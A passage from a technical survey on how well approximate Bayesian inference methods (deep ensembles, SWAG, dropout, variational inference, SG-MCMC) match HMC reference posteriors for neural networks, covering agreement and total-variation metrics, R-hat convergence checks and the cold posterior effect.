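Seven of the ten methods had a better log-likelihood than the ground truth. Noise alone makes a 95% interval 1.96 wide, so probabilistic backpropagation, at 2.01, added almost no uncertainty about the function, even though a quarter of the test range had no training data. It was not penalised for this because $0.1x^3$ stays within 0.1 of zero across the gap, so a confident guess happened to be right. The errors are also far below the noise level, so the test outputs evidently carried no noise, which further favours narrow intervals. Coverage, the share of test points inside the 95% interval, was 100% for every method, so it could not distinguish between them.

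Suppose that at a point in the gap the exact posterior predicts a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an overconfident approximation predicts the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true value is 0.1, the approximation's log-likelihood is −0.25 and the exact posterior's is −0.92. If the true value is 1.5, the approximation's is −4.73 and the exact posterior's is −2.04. Averaged over many functions drawn from the prior, the exact posterior always scores higher. But a benchmark contains only one function, which may vary unusually little for a draw from the prior, so the approximation can score higher on it.

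Scores were more informative when the data matched the prior. In the second regression task, HMC, the ground truth, had a log-likelihood of −1.40, while Bayes by Backprop scored −41 and probabilistic backpropagation −107. But SGHMC scored −1.27, slightly better than HMC, even though its intervals were 46% wider. A variational method with a different divergence had a better log-likelihood than the deep ensemble (−5.41 against −6.65), although its error was twice as large. In the corresponding classification task, the method with the highest accuracy, 86%, had a log-likelihood of −2.36, compared with −0.34 for HMC. Yao and colleagues conclude that test scores combine the effects of model choice and inference accuracy, and that researchers should assess the two separately.

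### Agreement and total variation

Plots of the predictions are no use for an image classifier with thousands of inputs. Izmailov and colleagues instead compared each method's predictions with those of their HMC samples, which had taken 61 million passes over the data, on every test image. They used two measures. Let $\hat{p}$ be the model average from HMC and $p$ the one from another method, on $n$ test images:

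$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j \hat{p}(j \mid x_i) = \arg\max_j p(j \mid x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big|\hat{p}(j \mid x_i) - p(j \mid x_i)\big|$$

Agreement is the share of images on which the two name the same top class, so higher is better. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move from one class to another to turn one prediction into the other, so lower is better. Here is an example with three images and three classes:

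| Image | HMC reference | Other method | Same top class? | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | No | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | Yes | 0.20 |

For image 1, the differences are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and half their sum gives a total variation of 0.20. Over the three images, agreement is 67% and average total variation is 0.15. The top classes differ on only one image, which has the smallest total variation because the reference gave its top two classes nearly equal probabilities. Agreement is sensitive to such near-ties and does not detect overconfidence like that on image 1, so both metrics are worth reporting.

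Neither formula uses the true labels, so a method that matches the reference exactly, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score. This is appropriate if the aim is to measure the quality of inference.

A more serious limitation is that both measures compare only averaged predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on some CIFAR-10 images, some HMC samples were nearly certain of the correct class and others were nearly certain of a wrong one. Suppose half the samples give a class a probability of 1 and half give it 0. A method whose samples all give 0.5 has a total variation of zero from that reference, even though its samples never disagree and so capture none of the epistemic uncertainty. Seligmann and colleagues, who used the same HMC samples as a reference, also caution that total variation between predictions does not support definite conclusions about the distribution over weights.

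### Did the reference chains converge?

The usual test for convergence is the R-hat diagnostic, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It compares several chains that started from different points. For any quantity computed from the samples, such as one weight or one predicted probability, let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $B$ the variance of the chains' means. With $M$ long chains,

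$$\hat{R} \approx 1 + \frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{B}{W}$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and the ratio is close to 1. If they are stuck in different places, $B$ is large compared with $W$. Many software packages report the square root of this ratio, but Izmailov and colleagues used the ratio itself, so their cutoff of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the more common scale.

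They computed R-hat for the class probabilities on the test sets. About 91% of the values for CIFAR-10 and 98% of those for IMDB were below 1.1. They took this to mean that one chain captures the variety of predictions on most inputs nearly as well as several do. Two other checks supported this. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. The accuracy of the samples also stopped depending on the burn-in length after about 50 samples on CIFAR-10 and almost immediately on IMDB.

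Chains can have an R-hat below 1.1 and still predict different classes. Suppose three chains give the class "cat" average probabilities of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, and the samples within each chain have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then $B = 0.0064$, $W = 0.09$ and R-hat is 1.09, which passes. If the only other plausible class is "dog", the first chain predicts a dog and the third predicts a cat. The test is easier to pass when the samples within each chain vary widely, as the HMC samples do on some images.

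Direct comparisons between the chains are therefore more revealing. Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain with the average of the other two. The top predictions agreed on 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the total variation was 0.074. On corrupted versions of the images, agreement fell to 86.0% and total variation rose to 0.133.

Seligmann and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that critics consider this kind of agreement too low for the samples to represent the true posterior. The criticism comes from *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022), which argues that treating only some of a network's weights as uncertain works as well as treating all of them that way. Sharma and colleagues found that all three chains made the same prediction on 90% of images in the ordinary test set and on fewer than 60% for some corruptions.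 To estimate how much disagreement chance alone would cause, they resampled the first chain with replacement to build artificial chains, which agreed on more than 94% of images in every data set. Because the real chains disagreed far more often, Sharma and colleagues concluded that no chain had explored the full range of predictions and that more chains would probably reach regions that none of the three had visited.

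The 90% and the 94.0% are consistent with each other. On the 10% of images where the three chains are not unanimous, usually two agree and one differs. A given chain is the one that differs on about 3.3% of images. On the remaining 6.7%, one of the other two differs, and their average disagrees with the given chain roughly half the time, which adds another 3.3%. The total expected disagreement is therefore about 6.7%, close to the measured 6.0%. The two studies found about the same amount of disagreement but differ in what they conclude from it.

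The original paper by Izmailov and colleagues predates the criticism but partly answers it. They concede that nobody can verify convergence in general, because most of the posterior probability may lie in a region that no chain has found. They also concede that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space, but write that in the space of predictions "we cannot find evidence of non-mixing". That last claim is hard to defend for corrupted images, given the paper's own figure of 86.0%.

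The resampling test is also flawed because it treats the 240 samples in a chain as independent. Successive samples are usually correlated, so the test understates how much a chain of that length varies by chance. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from chains that are too short rather than stuck. The reference is imperfect either way, and the size of its error matters more than the cause.

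The published figures allow a rough estimate of the reference's error, assuming that the three chains have independent errors of equal size. The difference between one chain and the average of the other two is then $\sqrt{1.5}$ times the error of a single chain, while the error of all three pooled is $\sqrt{1/3}$ times that of a single chain. The pooled reference would therefore be off by about 47% of the measured differences, which is a total variation of 0.035 on the ordinary test images and 0.063 on the corrupted ones. A method that scores 0.10 against the reference on ordinary images could be anywhere from 0.065 to 0.135 away from the result of pooling a very large number of such chains. The reference is precise enough to separate good approximations from poor ones but not to rank close competitors, and it is less precise for corrupted images.

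The estimate leaves out any error that all three chains share. Baglioni and colleagues' chains, described in the previous section, settled into a false equilibrium for hundreds of NUTS samples. Three chains in the same false equilibrium would agree with each other and have an R-hat of 1.

Sharma and colleagues go further, arguing that if 512 TPUs cannot produce an accurate posterior, researchers should stop treating full Bayesian inference as the ultimate goal and judge methods by how useful their predictions are. This is reasonable for someone who only needs predictions, but it does not help establish whether a method's success or failure comes from the Bayesian model or the approximation, which was Yao and colleagues' concern.

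### Why individual weights are a poor guide

Izmailov and colleagues also computed R-hat for their networks' weights. Most values were small, but some were very large, which shows that the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. This alone is weak evidence of a problem with the predictions.

The two-weight network from the first section, $f(x) = v\tanh(ux)$, shows why, since its two mirror-image modes compute the same function. Suppose one chain stays in the mode where $u$ averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a second stays in the mirror-image mode, where $u$ averages −0.9. Then $B = 1.62$, $W = 0.36$ and R-hat for $u$ is 7.75, far above the value of 1 expected at convergence. Yet the two chains give the same distribution of predictions at every input, so R-hat for the output is 1. Larger networks have the same problem when hidden units can be swapped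 without changing the function. A given unit may then compute different features in different chains.

Even a perfect sampler would not make the weights more informative, because it would visit both copies equally often and the posterior means of $u$ and $v$ would be exactly zero. A network with those weights outputs zero everywhere, whereas the posterior's mean output at $x = 1$ is 0.56.

A low R-hat for a weight can be uninformative too. In the ResNet-20, the data barely constrained most weights individually. Chains can easily have similar distributions for such a weight but different distributions for the combinations of weights that determine the function.

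Yao and colleagues found a related problem in their first regression task. Histograms of the individual weights in the HMC samples looked close to normal. But when they drew weights from a multivariate normal with the same means and covariances as the samples, the mean and variance of the predictions were very different from the ground truth. The weights depended on each other in ways that neither the histograms nor the pairwise correlations captured. This dependence also weakens their check on the ground truth, because they judged HMC's convergence by plotting individual weights over time.

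Sommer and Rügamer call weight diagnostics uninformative for networks with weight-space symmetries. They consider designing a convergence test for Bayesian neural networks an open problem, partly because tests on predictions give worse scores when chains find different modes.

### The gap between the ELBO and the evidence

Variational methods offer a measure that needs no reference samples. The ELBO equals the log evidence minus the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, so if the log evidence is known, subtracting the ELBO from it gives the divergence. For the independent normal distributions tried earlier on the two-weight network, the divergence is −1.61 − (−2.35) = 0.74 nats.

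The difficulty is computing the evidence, $p(D)$. For very small problems, it can be estimated by drawing weights from the prior many times and averaging the likelihood. A thousand draws give the evidence of the two-weight network to within a few per cent. The method needs roughly $e^K$ draws, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior in nats, so ten million draws are enough for about 16 nats. If the divergence is 1,000 nats, no computer can make enough draws.

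Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, used this approach on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They generated the data by drawing one set of weights from the prior, evaluating the network at a few dozen inputs between −4 and 4, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior was therefore correct, so any gap had to come from the inference. They estimated the log evidence from 10 million prior draws and each method's ELBO from 10,000 samples, and repeated this for 40 assumed noise levels between 0.01 and 10.

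The comparison included a factorised Gaussian, Gaussians with correlations within each unit, within each layer or across the whole network, and Rochussen and Fortuin's method. Their method trains auxiliary networks to turn a data set into an approximate posterior, one layer at a time, with each layer's distribution depending on the weights sampled for the layers before it. This approximation came close to the true posterior. The gap between the approximate and true posteriors grew for every method as the assumed noise shrank, and it grew most for the Gaussians. As a result, using the ELBO to choose the noise level would have given a value above the true 0.1.

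The full-covariance Gaussian did very poorly, even though it can represent correlations between every pair of weights in the network. Optimisation may be part of the reason, since this Gaussian needed an initial learning rate ten times lower than the factorised one. The evidence estimates are least reliable at the smallest noise levels, because few prior draws fit the data that closely. The estimates there are probably too low, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

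Even an exact value of the gap can be misleading, because it measures distance in weight space and counts symmetric copies as separate. The 20 units in each layer can be ordered in $20!$ ways. If the copies were well separated, an approximation that matched one copy perfectly and missed all the others would have a gap of $2\log(20!) \approx 85$ nats, even though its predictions were exact. Comparisons between methods that each cover one copy are still fair, since the penalty is the same for all of them. The gap can also be small when the approximation's variances are much too small, as in the earlier example with many correlated weights.

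The gap is also defined only for methods that give a probability density over weights. MCMC and deep ensembles produce a set of networks, which has no ELBO, so comparing them with variational inference still requires measures such as agreement and total variation.

Test scores can measure the quality of inference if the prior is right, and Rochussen and Fortuin tried this in a second experiment. They learned a prior from thousands of related data sets, then applied six inference methods, including a factorised Gaussian and a form of HMC, to 16 new data sets from the same source. They did this for three kinds of synthetic function and for rainfall over central Europe, where they withheld all the observations from Switzerland. The learned prior almost always gave better predictions than a standard one, but the inference methods still differed considerably. When the prior matches the data, those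 differences reflect the quality of inference much more directly than under a standard prior. Learning such a prior takes many similar data sets, which a single image collection such as CIFAR-10 does not provide.

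## Which approximations come closest to the sampled posterior?

Deep ensembles come closer to the HMC reference than a factorised Gaussian does, and good stochastic-gradient MCMC comes slightly closer than a deep ensemble. The best published results come from ensembles whose members also vary at random, for example through dropout. These rankings rest on a few image data sets and mostly on one small network. The training procedure also affects the results about as much as the choice of method does.

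### The 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues trained the same ResNet-20 with seven faster methods and compared the predictions with those of their HMC samples. The deep ensemble had 50 networks, and the factorised Gaussian's predictions were averaged over 50 samples. The figures for corrupted images are averages over 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
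|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
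| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |

The HMC row is a realistic limit, because even another HMC run of the same length would not match the reference exactly. On ordinary images, the gap between the single network and that limit is 0.190 − 0.074 = 0.116. The factorised Gaussian closes about 47% of that gap, the deep ensemble 65%, SGLD 69% and cyclical SGHMC 78%. The order is the same on corrupted images, where every method is much further from the reference.

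Four of the methods lie between 0.109 and 0.115, which is too close to rank when the reference itself is probably off by about 0.035. In their preprint, Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble beats both SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for ordinary images, but in their table it is worse by 0.005 and 0.006. The ensemble leads both on agreement for corrupted images. The table is therefore consistent with the claim in their abstract that ensembles are about as close to HMC as SGLD is, but not with their broader conclusion that ensembles approximate the model average better than the accepted Bayesian methods, unless the comparison is with the factorised Gaussian.

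Accuracy does not reliably indicate how closely a method matches HMC. Cyclical SGHMC is as accurate as a single HMC chain, but its top class differs from that of the HMC reference on 7.3% of the images. The preconditioned version is one percentage point less accurate than the deep ensemble but slightly closer to HMC by total variation.

Better calibration can mean a worse match to HMC, because HMC itself is underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Izmailov and colleagues found that the deep ensemble and the factorised Gaussian were the best calibrated of the methods whose calibration curves they plotted, but both were more confident than HMC. SGLD and preconditioned cyclical SGHMC matched HMC's confidence more closely and shared its underconfidence.

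### Spread within a mode and across modes

A deep ensemble covers several modes but represents each one by a single point. Seligmann and colleagues tested methods that describe the region around one mode, and ensembles of those methods, which describe the regions around several. They compared all of these against the same HMC samples, using the same ResNet-20 architecture and 50 weight samples for each prediction.

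Two of the methods tested need little more than ordinary training. SWAG saves the weights at intervals late in training and fits a Gaussian to them, with a few shared directions to capture correlations. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units at prediction time, here at a rate of 10%, so each run uses a slightly different network. The version of rank-1 variational inference tested had four components, which makes it partly an ensemble.

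The table adds each method's average confidence, calculated from the published accuracy and signed calibration error. The last column gives results for the most severe corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement | Total variation | Total variation, severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC reference | 90.3% | 83.5% | | | |
| One trained network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 0.172 | 0.390 |
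| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 0.161 | 0.353 |
| IVON | 84.2% | 81.8% | 87.4% | 0.145 | 0.290 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.144 | 0.310 |
| Dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.132 | 0.277 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 91.0% | 0.130 | 0.277 |
| Rank-1 variational inference | 88.1% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 0.116 | 0.262 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 92.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% | 0.122 | 0.247 |
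| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.116 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 94.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 0.107 | 0.228 |
| Ensemble of IVON | 88.1% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 0.107 | 0.224 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that SWAG, dropout and IVON each approximate the posterior better than a deep ensemble. Measured by total variation, SWAG and dropout are clearly better, while IVON only ties with the ensemble on ordinary images and does better on corrupted ones. Measured by agreement, the deep ensemble beats all three on ordinary images.

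The gains from the two kinds of spread nearly add up. Compared with a single trained network, SWAG cuts the total variation by 0.042, a deep ensemble cuts it by 0.028, and combining the two cuts it by 0.065. Bayes by Backprop, which fits a factorised Gaussian, cuts it by only 0.011, so describing the region around a mode helps a lot only if the description is good. Last-layer Laplace, which places a Gaussian on the final layer alone, barely improves on the single network (0.169).

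Much of the improvement seems to come from matching HMC's low confidence. The ensemble of SWAG and the rank-1 method are among the closest methods, and their average confidence is almost exactly the same as HMC's. But matching HMC's confidence is not enough, because a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer had an average confidence of 84.1%, yet its total variation of 0.178 was worse than the single network's.

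IVON's position is less certain because this run probably fitted the data poorly. Its accuracy was 84.2%, far below the 92.7% that Shen and colleagues later reported for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Seligmann and colleagues found IVON's prior hard to tune, and training often diverged when the prior was wide.

On CIFAR-10, the simple methods, SWAG and dropout, took about as long as ordinary training, while IVON took about three times as long and Bayes by Backprop about five times. A single SWAG run therefore needed only a fraction of the training that a deep ensemble did, and it came closer to HMC.

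### Do the 2021 and 2023 results conflict?

The two rankings are compatible because they mostly cover different methods. Izmailov and colleagues did not report agreement or total variation for SWAG, dropout or IVON. The only comparison in both studies is between a deep ensemble and a factorised Gaussian. The ensemble was closer to the sampled posterior by 0.021 in the 2021 study and by 0.017 in the 2023 study.

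The absolute figures differ between the two studies. The deep ensemble's total variation is 0.115 in the first and 0.144 in the second, and its accuracy rises from 88.5% to 94.4%. The HMC reference is 90.3% accurate in the second study, so the ensemble must disagree with it on at least 4.1% of images. The ensemble's higher accuracy therefore makes more than half of their 7.7% disagreement unavoidable.

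Data augmentation is the likely reason. Seligmann and colleagues' settings for IVON include a correction for it, which suggests that they trained on randomly altered copies of the images. The HMC chains used only the original images. Augmentation improves accuracy, but it also changes the likelihood, so the networks approximate a different posterior from the one HMC sampled. Ensemble size may matter too, since Seligmann and colleagues generally used five members instead of 50.

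### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues ran this kind of comparison as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. As they explain in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the goal was to match HMC's predictions rather than to perform well on a particular task. Entrants could use any method. The competition's website, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, allowed data augmentation but warned that the HMC sampler did not use it.

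Shen and colleagues list the scores of the top three entries and of the 2024 version of IVON. MedMNIST is a collection of small medical images, and UCI refers to small tables of data for regression. Regression is scored by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one predicted distribution into the other, so lower is better.

| Entry | CIFAR-10: agreement | CIFAR-10: total variation | MedMNIST: agreement | MedMNIST: total variation | UCI: distance |
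|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: ensemble of IVON (early version) | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Second: ensemble of SWAG, combined with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Third: sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of IVON (2024 version, not entered) | 78.2% | 0.204 | 89.1% | 0.097 | 0.075 |

The CIFAR-10 scores are far below the 92% agreement that good methods reached in the other studies. They look more like the results for corrupted images, so the test conditions must have differed, and the scores are useful only for comparing entries. The top three entries are close on both image tasks, and second place slightly beat first place on MedMNIST. The clearest lead was on the regression data.

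The competition drew hundreds of submissions, and every winning entry represented several modes of the posterior. Wilson and colleagues take this as evidence that covering multiple modes matters, and that researchers should stop treating deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. The results are good evidence for the first point, but they don't show that a plain ensemble is enough, because the top two entries also added spread around each mode. Seligmann and colleagues note that competition entries are usually heavily tuned for the task, which limits what we can learn from them about the underlying methods.

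### Dropout ensembles tuned to match HMC

*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) reported the closest match to the HMC reference among the studies here. Its ensemble was 50 copies of the ResNet-20 trained with dropout, each run once per image with dropout still on, so prediction takes as many network runs as an ordinary deep ensemble of the same size.

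Their argument for the method uses the prior term of the ELBO. If an approximation consists of $K$ narrow spikes in weight space, spreading the probability over all of them reduces the KL divergence from the prior by $\log K$, compared with a single spike. For 50 networks, that is 3.9 nats. Dropout turns each network into a vast number of possible ones and reduces the divergence further. With a dropout rate $p$, the reduction for each unit is

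$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is about 0.33 nats at a rate of 10%, or 325 nats for 1,000 units. The ELBO improves only if the thinned networks still fit the data, and Balabanov and colleagues note that a better objective doesn't guarantee better test scores.

The comparison covered a dropout ensemble, an ordinary ensemble, and an ensemble of networks whose weights were averaged over late training. The HMC samples from all three chains have an accuracy of 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 67.4% on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes.

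| Data and method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: deep ensemble | 88.8% | 92.5% | 0.100 | 79.8% | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10: weight-averaged ensemble | 88.5% | 92.3% | 0.116 | 80.2% | 0.209 |
| CIFAR-10: dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 94.1% | 0.080 | 83.1% | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-100: deep ensemble | 62.8% | 71.4% | 0.298 | 53.3% | 0.397 |
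| CIFAR-100: weight-averaged ensemble | 61.9% | 70.3% | 0.313 | 53.4% | 0.399 |
| CIFAR-100: dropout ensemble | 68.5% | 77.2% | 0.222 | 61.1% | 0.320 |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the dropout ensemble is about as close to HMC as one HMC chain is to the other two (94.0% agreement and 0.074 total variation). It is also closer than cyclical SGHMC, which has a total variation of 0.099. On corrupted images, it is further from HMC than a single HMC chain, which has a total variation of 0.133.

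These results favor the method because Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to match HMC. They tuned the weight-averaged ensemble the same way, but an ordinary deep ensemble has no comparable setting to adjust. Someone working on a new problem has no HMC samples to tune against. The experiment shows that a dropout ensemble can imitate the sampled posterior on CIFAR when tuned to do so, but not that it will without that tuning.

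A small test in the same study supports this caution. It used a network with two hidden layers of 10 units on three artificial data sets, with four NUTS chains of 2,000 samples as the reference. Dropout ensembles did worse than ordinary ensembles. The best method was a variant without a dropout rate, in which each unit switches at random between two sets of trained weights. It improved on the ordinary ensemble by about 10% on average, but not for familiar inputs when the classes overlapped most. On CIFAR, it did worse than plain dropout.

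The ordinary ensemble in the CIFAR-10 table has a total variation of 0.100, well below the 0.115 that Izmailov and colleagues measured for an ensemble of the same size and architecture. Balabanov and colleagues attribute such differences to their training procedure, in which the Bayesian formulation fixes the weight decay and removes the need to stop training early. This makes sense, because changing the weight decay changes the prior, and therefore the posterior that the ensemble approximates.

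Deep ensembles of this network have therefore scored 0.100, 0.115 and 0.144 in three studies. That range is larger than the gap between the ensemble and cyclical SGHMC in the 2021 table. If a new method beats a published ensemble by 0.02, the whole improvement may come from its training recipe. A fair test would retrain the ensemble with the reference's prior and without augmentation.

### Small regression problems without a reference

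Two later studies had no reference posterior and compared methods only by their test scores.

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, later retitled *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, reported the experiments mentioned earlier in which variational inference gave better uncertainty estimates than MCMC. Their main data set had 500 noisy observations of the function $x^2\sin(10x)$ for inputs between 0 and 2. The networks had either one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units or up to six layers of 20 units. They used NUTS for MCMC, with 1,000 warm-up samples and 1,000 to 4,000 kept samples, and measured prediction error and the coverage of the 95% interval.

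With one hidden layer, NUTS predicted more accurately at every width, but its intervals for the underlying function were too narrow. The factorised Gaussian with ReLU units gave a better balance of accuracy, coverage and computing time. With sigmoid units and a width of 1,000 or more, its predictions did not reflect the data, as Coker and colleagues' theorem predicts. With ReLU units, adding layers improved the factorised Gaussian but made NUTS worse. NUTS also took 15 to 30 times as long with six layers as with one.

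When the networks were trained on the middle of the input range and tested on its edges, the coverage of NUTS fell to almost zero, so its intervals missed nearly all the true values. Averaging ten variational fits from different starting points improved accuracy and coverage. At a width of 20, one NUTS run took as long as 35 variational fits.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that NUTS was overconfident because it explored the posterior poorly. This may not be the full explanation, because neither the error nor the coverage improved much when they combined ten NUTS runs from different starting points. If the runs had been stuck in modes with different predictions, pooling them should have widened the intervals.

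The exact posterior may be overconfident here. The model's noise level has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.001, while the noise in the data has a scale of 0.25. If these numbers are standard deviations, the most probable noise level under the posterior would be about 0.07, even if the network fitted the true function perfectly. A model that underestimates the noise treats some of it as signal and becomes too sure of the function. NUTS would then reproduce the model's flaws, while the factorised Gaussian would cover more of the truth by accident, because it can be too uncertain near the data. Testing this would require a sampler known to have converged, or a noise prior that fits the data.

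### Ensembles against variational inference for atomic energies

*Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the methods on networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on the atoms. These networks are far faster than quantum-mechanical calculations. Uncertainty estimates matter here because a simulation can reach arrangements unlike any in the training data.

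The main data set has 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. Each network has two hidden layers of 15 tanh units for each element, or 2,642 weights in total. Farris and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with two kinds of variational inference. One used a factorised Gaussian with local reparameterisation, and the other used a radial distribution, which draws a random direction for the weights and a single shared distance from the mean. They trained each method on the full data and again on a fifth of it, with five random seeds each time.

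The table gives errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Calibration error here is the typical gap between an interval's stated probability and the share of true values that fall inside it.

| Training data | Method | Average error | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Factorised Gaussian | 21 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| Full | Radial | 21 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| Full | Deep ensemble | 6 | 4.2 | 0.10 |
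| One fifth | Factorised Gaussian | 54 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| One fifth | Radial | 77 | −58 | 0.05 |
| One fifth | Deep ensemble | 35 | 3.3 | 0.20 |

The ensemble has the best average error and log-likelihood with both amounts of data. On the smaller set, the factorised Gaussian's one advantage is its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight and is 259 against the ensemble's 291. On a second data set of 7,165 small organic molecules, the variational networks were competitive or better on energy error and calibration.

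The radial method has the best calibration on the reduced data but by far the worst log-likelihood. A few of its predictions were badly wrong and had small stated uncertainties. A value 20 predicted standard deviations from the mean lowers that prediction's log-likelihood by 200, but it counts as one miss in the calibration error, the same as a value three standard deviations away.

The variational fits may also have been poor. Automated tuning gave the factorised Gaussian a starting spread of only 0.00002 on the full data, under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.39. Training it on energies alone lowered its average energy error from 21 to 14. For the forces, Farris and colleagues used the mean weights instead of averaging over samples, because the forces from individual samples varied so much that averaging made the predictions worse.

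Without a reference posterior, the study cannot show whether the ensemble did better because it is closer to the posterior or because the posterior itself predicts poorly under these priors. This is one of the few practical problems where researchers could probably sample one. The titanium dioxide networks have about half as many weights as the 5,426-weight network that Sommer and colleagues sampled with NUTS in several hours, although computing forces would make each gradient slower.

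## Does sharpening the posterior improve predictions?

The comparison on atomic energies left open whether the exact posterior predicts poorly. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) argued in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that it does for common image and text classifiers, because their networks predicted better after they artificially sharpened the posterior. Later work traced most of the gain on images to flaws in the model rather than in Bayesian averaging, namely data augmentation and a likelihood that treats clean labels as noisy.

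### Posterior temperature

The posterior temperature $T$ sharpens or flattens the posterior:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Researchers call it a cold posterior when $T < 1$ and a warm one when $T > 1$.

Suppose that only two settings of the weights are possible. Setting A has a posterior probability of 0.8 and gives an image a 0.9 chance of showing a cat. Setting B has a posterior probability of 0.2 and gives the same image a 0.3 chance. The odds of A against B are 4 to 1, and the temperature raises them to the power $1/T$:

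| $T$ | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Model average for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | over 99.999% | 0.90 |

At $T = 0.1$, setting B has almost no posterior weight, so the prediction is nearly that of the MAP solution. Sharpening the posterior this much is equivalent to repeating every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten.

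In a sampler such as SGHMC, the temperature only scales the variance of the injected noise, so several very cold chains are effectively a deep ensemble.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM, a small text network, on the IMDB film reviews. They gave every weight a normal prior with variance 1 and sampled the weights with stochastic-gradient MCMC, using preconditioning and a cyclical step size. On CIFAR-10 they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes over randomly flipped and cropped images and kept 27 networks, one from the end of each cycle.

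At $T = 1$, ResNet-20's averaged predictions reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for one network after ordinary training. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved clearly once $T$ fell below 0.1. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions beat both the $T = 1$ posterior and the single trained network. On IMDB, accuracy was 82.0% at $T = 1$, and the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Ordinary training also beat $T = 1$ on IMDB, but Wenzel and colleagues picked the baseline's best epoch by its test score, which favors the baseline.

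If the prior and likelihood describe the data correctly, no other temperature can beat $T = 1$ on average. A gain from sharpening therefore means that the prior, the likelihood or the sampling is wrong. If the sampling had been accurate, closer approximations to the posterior would have made predictions worse, and Wenzel and colleagues asked "what is the use of more accurate approximations?"

Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had sharpened the posterior, often without emphasising it. One group did so by a programming mistake, and several variational inference papers multiplied the prior term by factors between 0.5 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T = 1$, where the posterior is not sharpened.

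### Was the sampling inaccurate?

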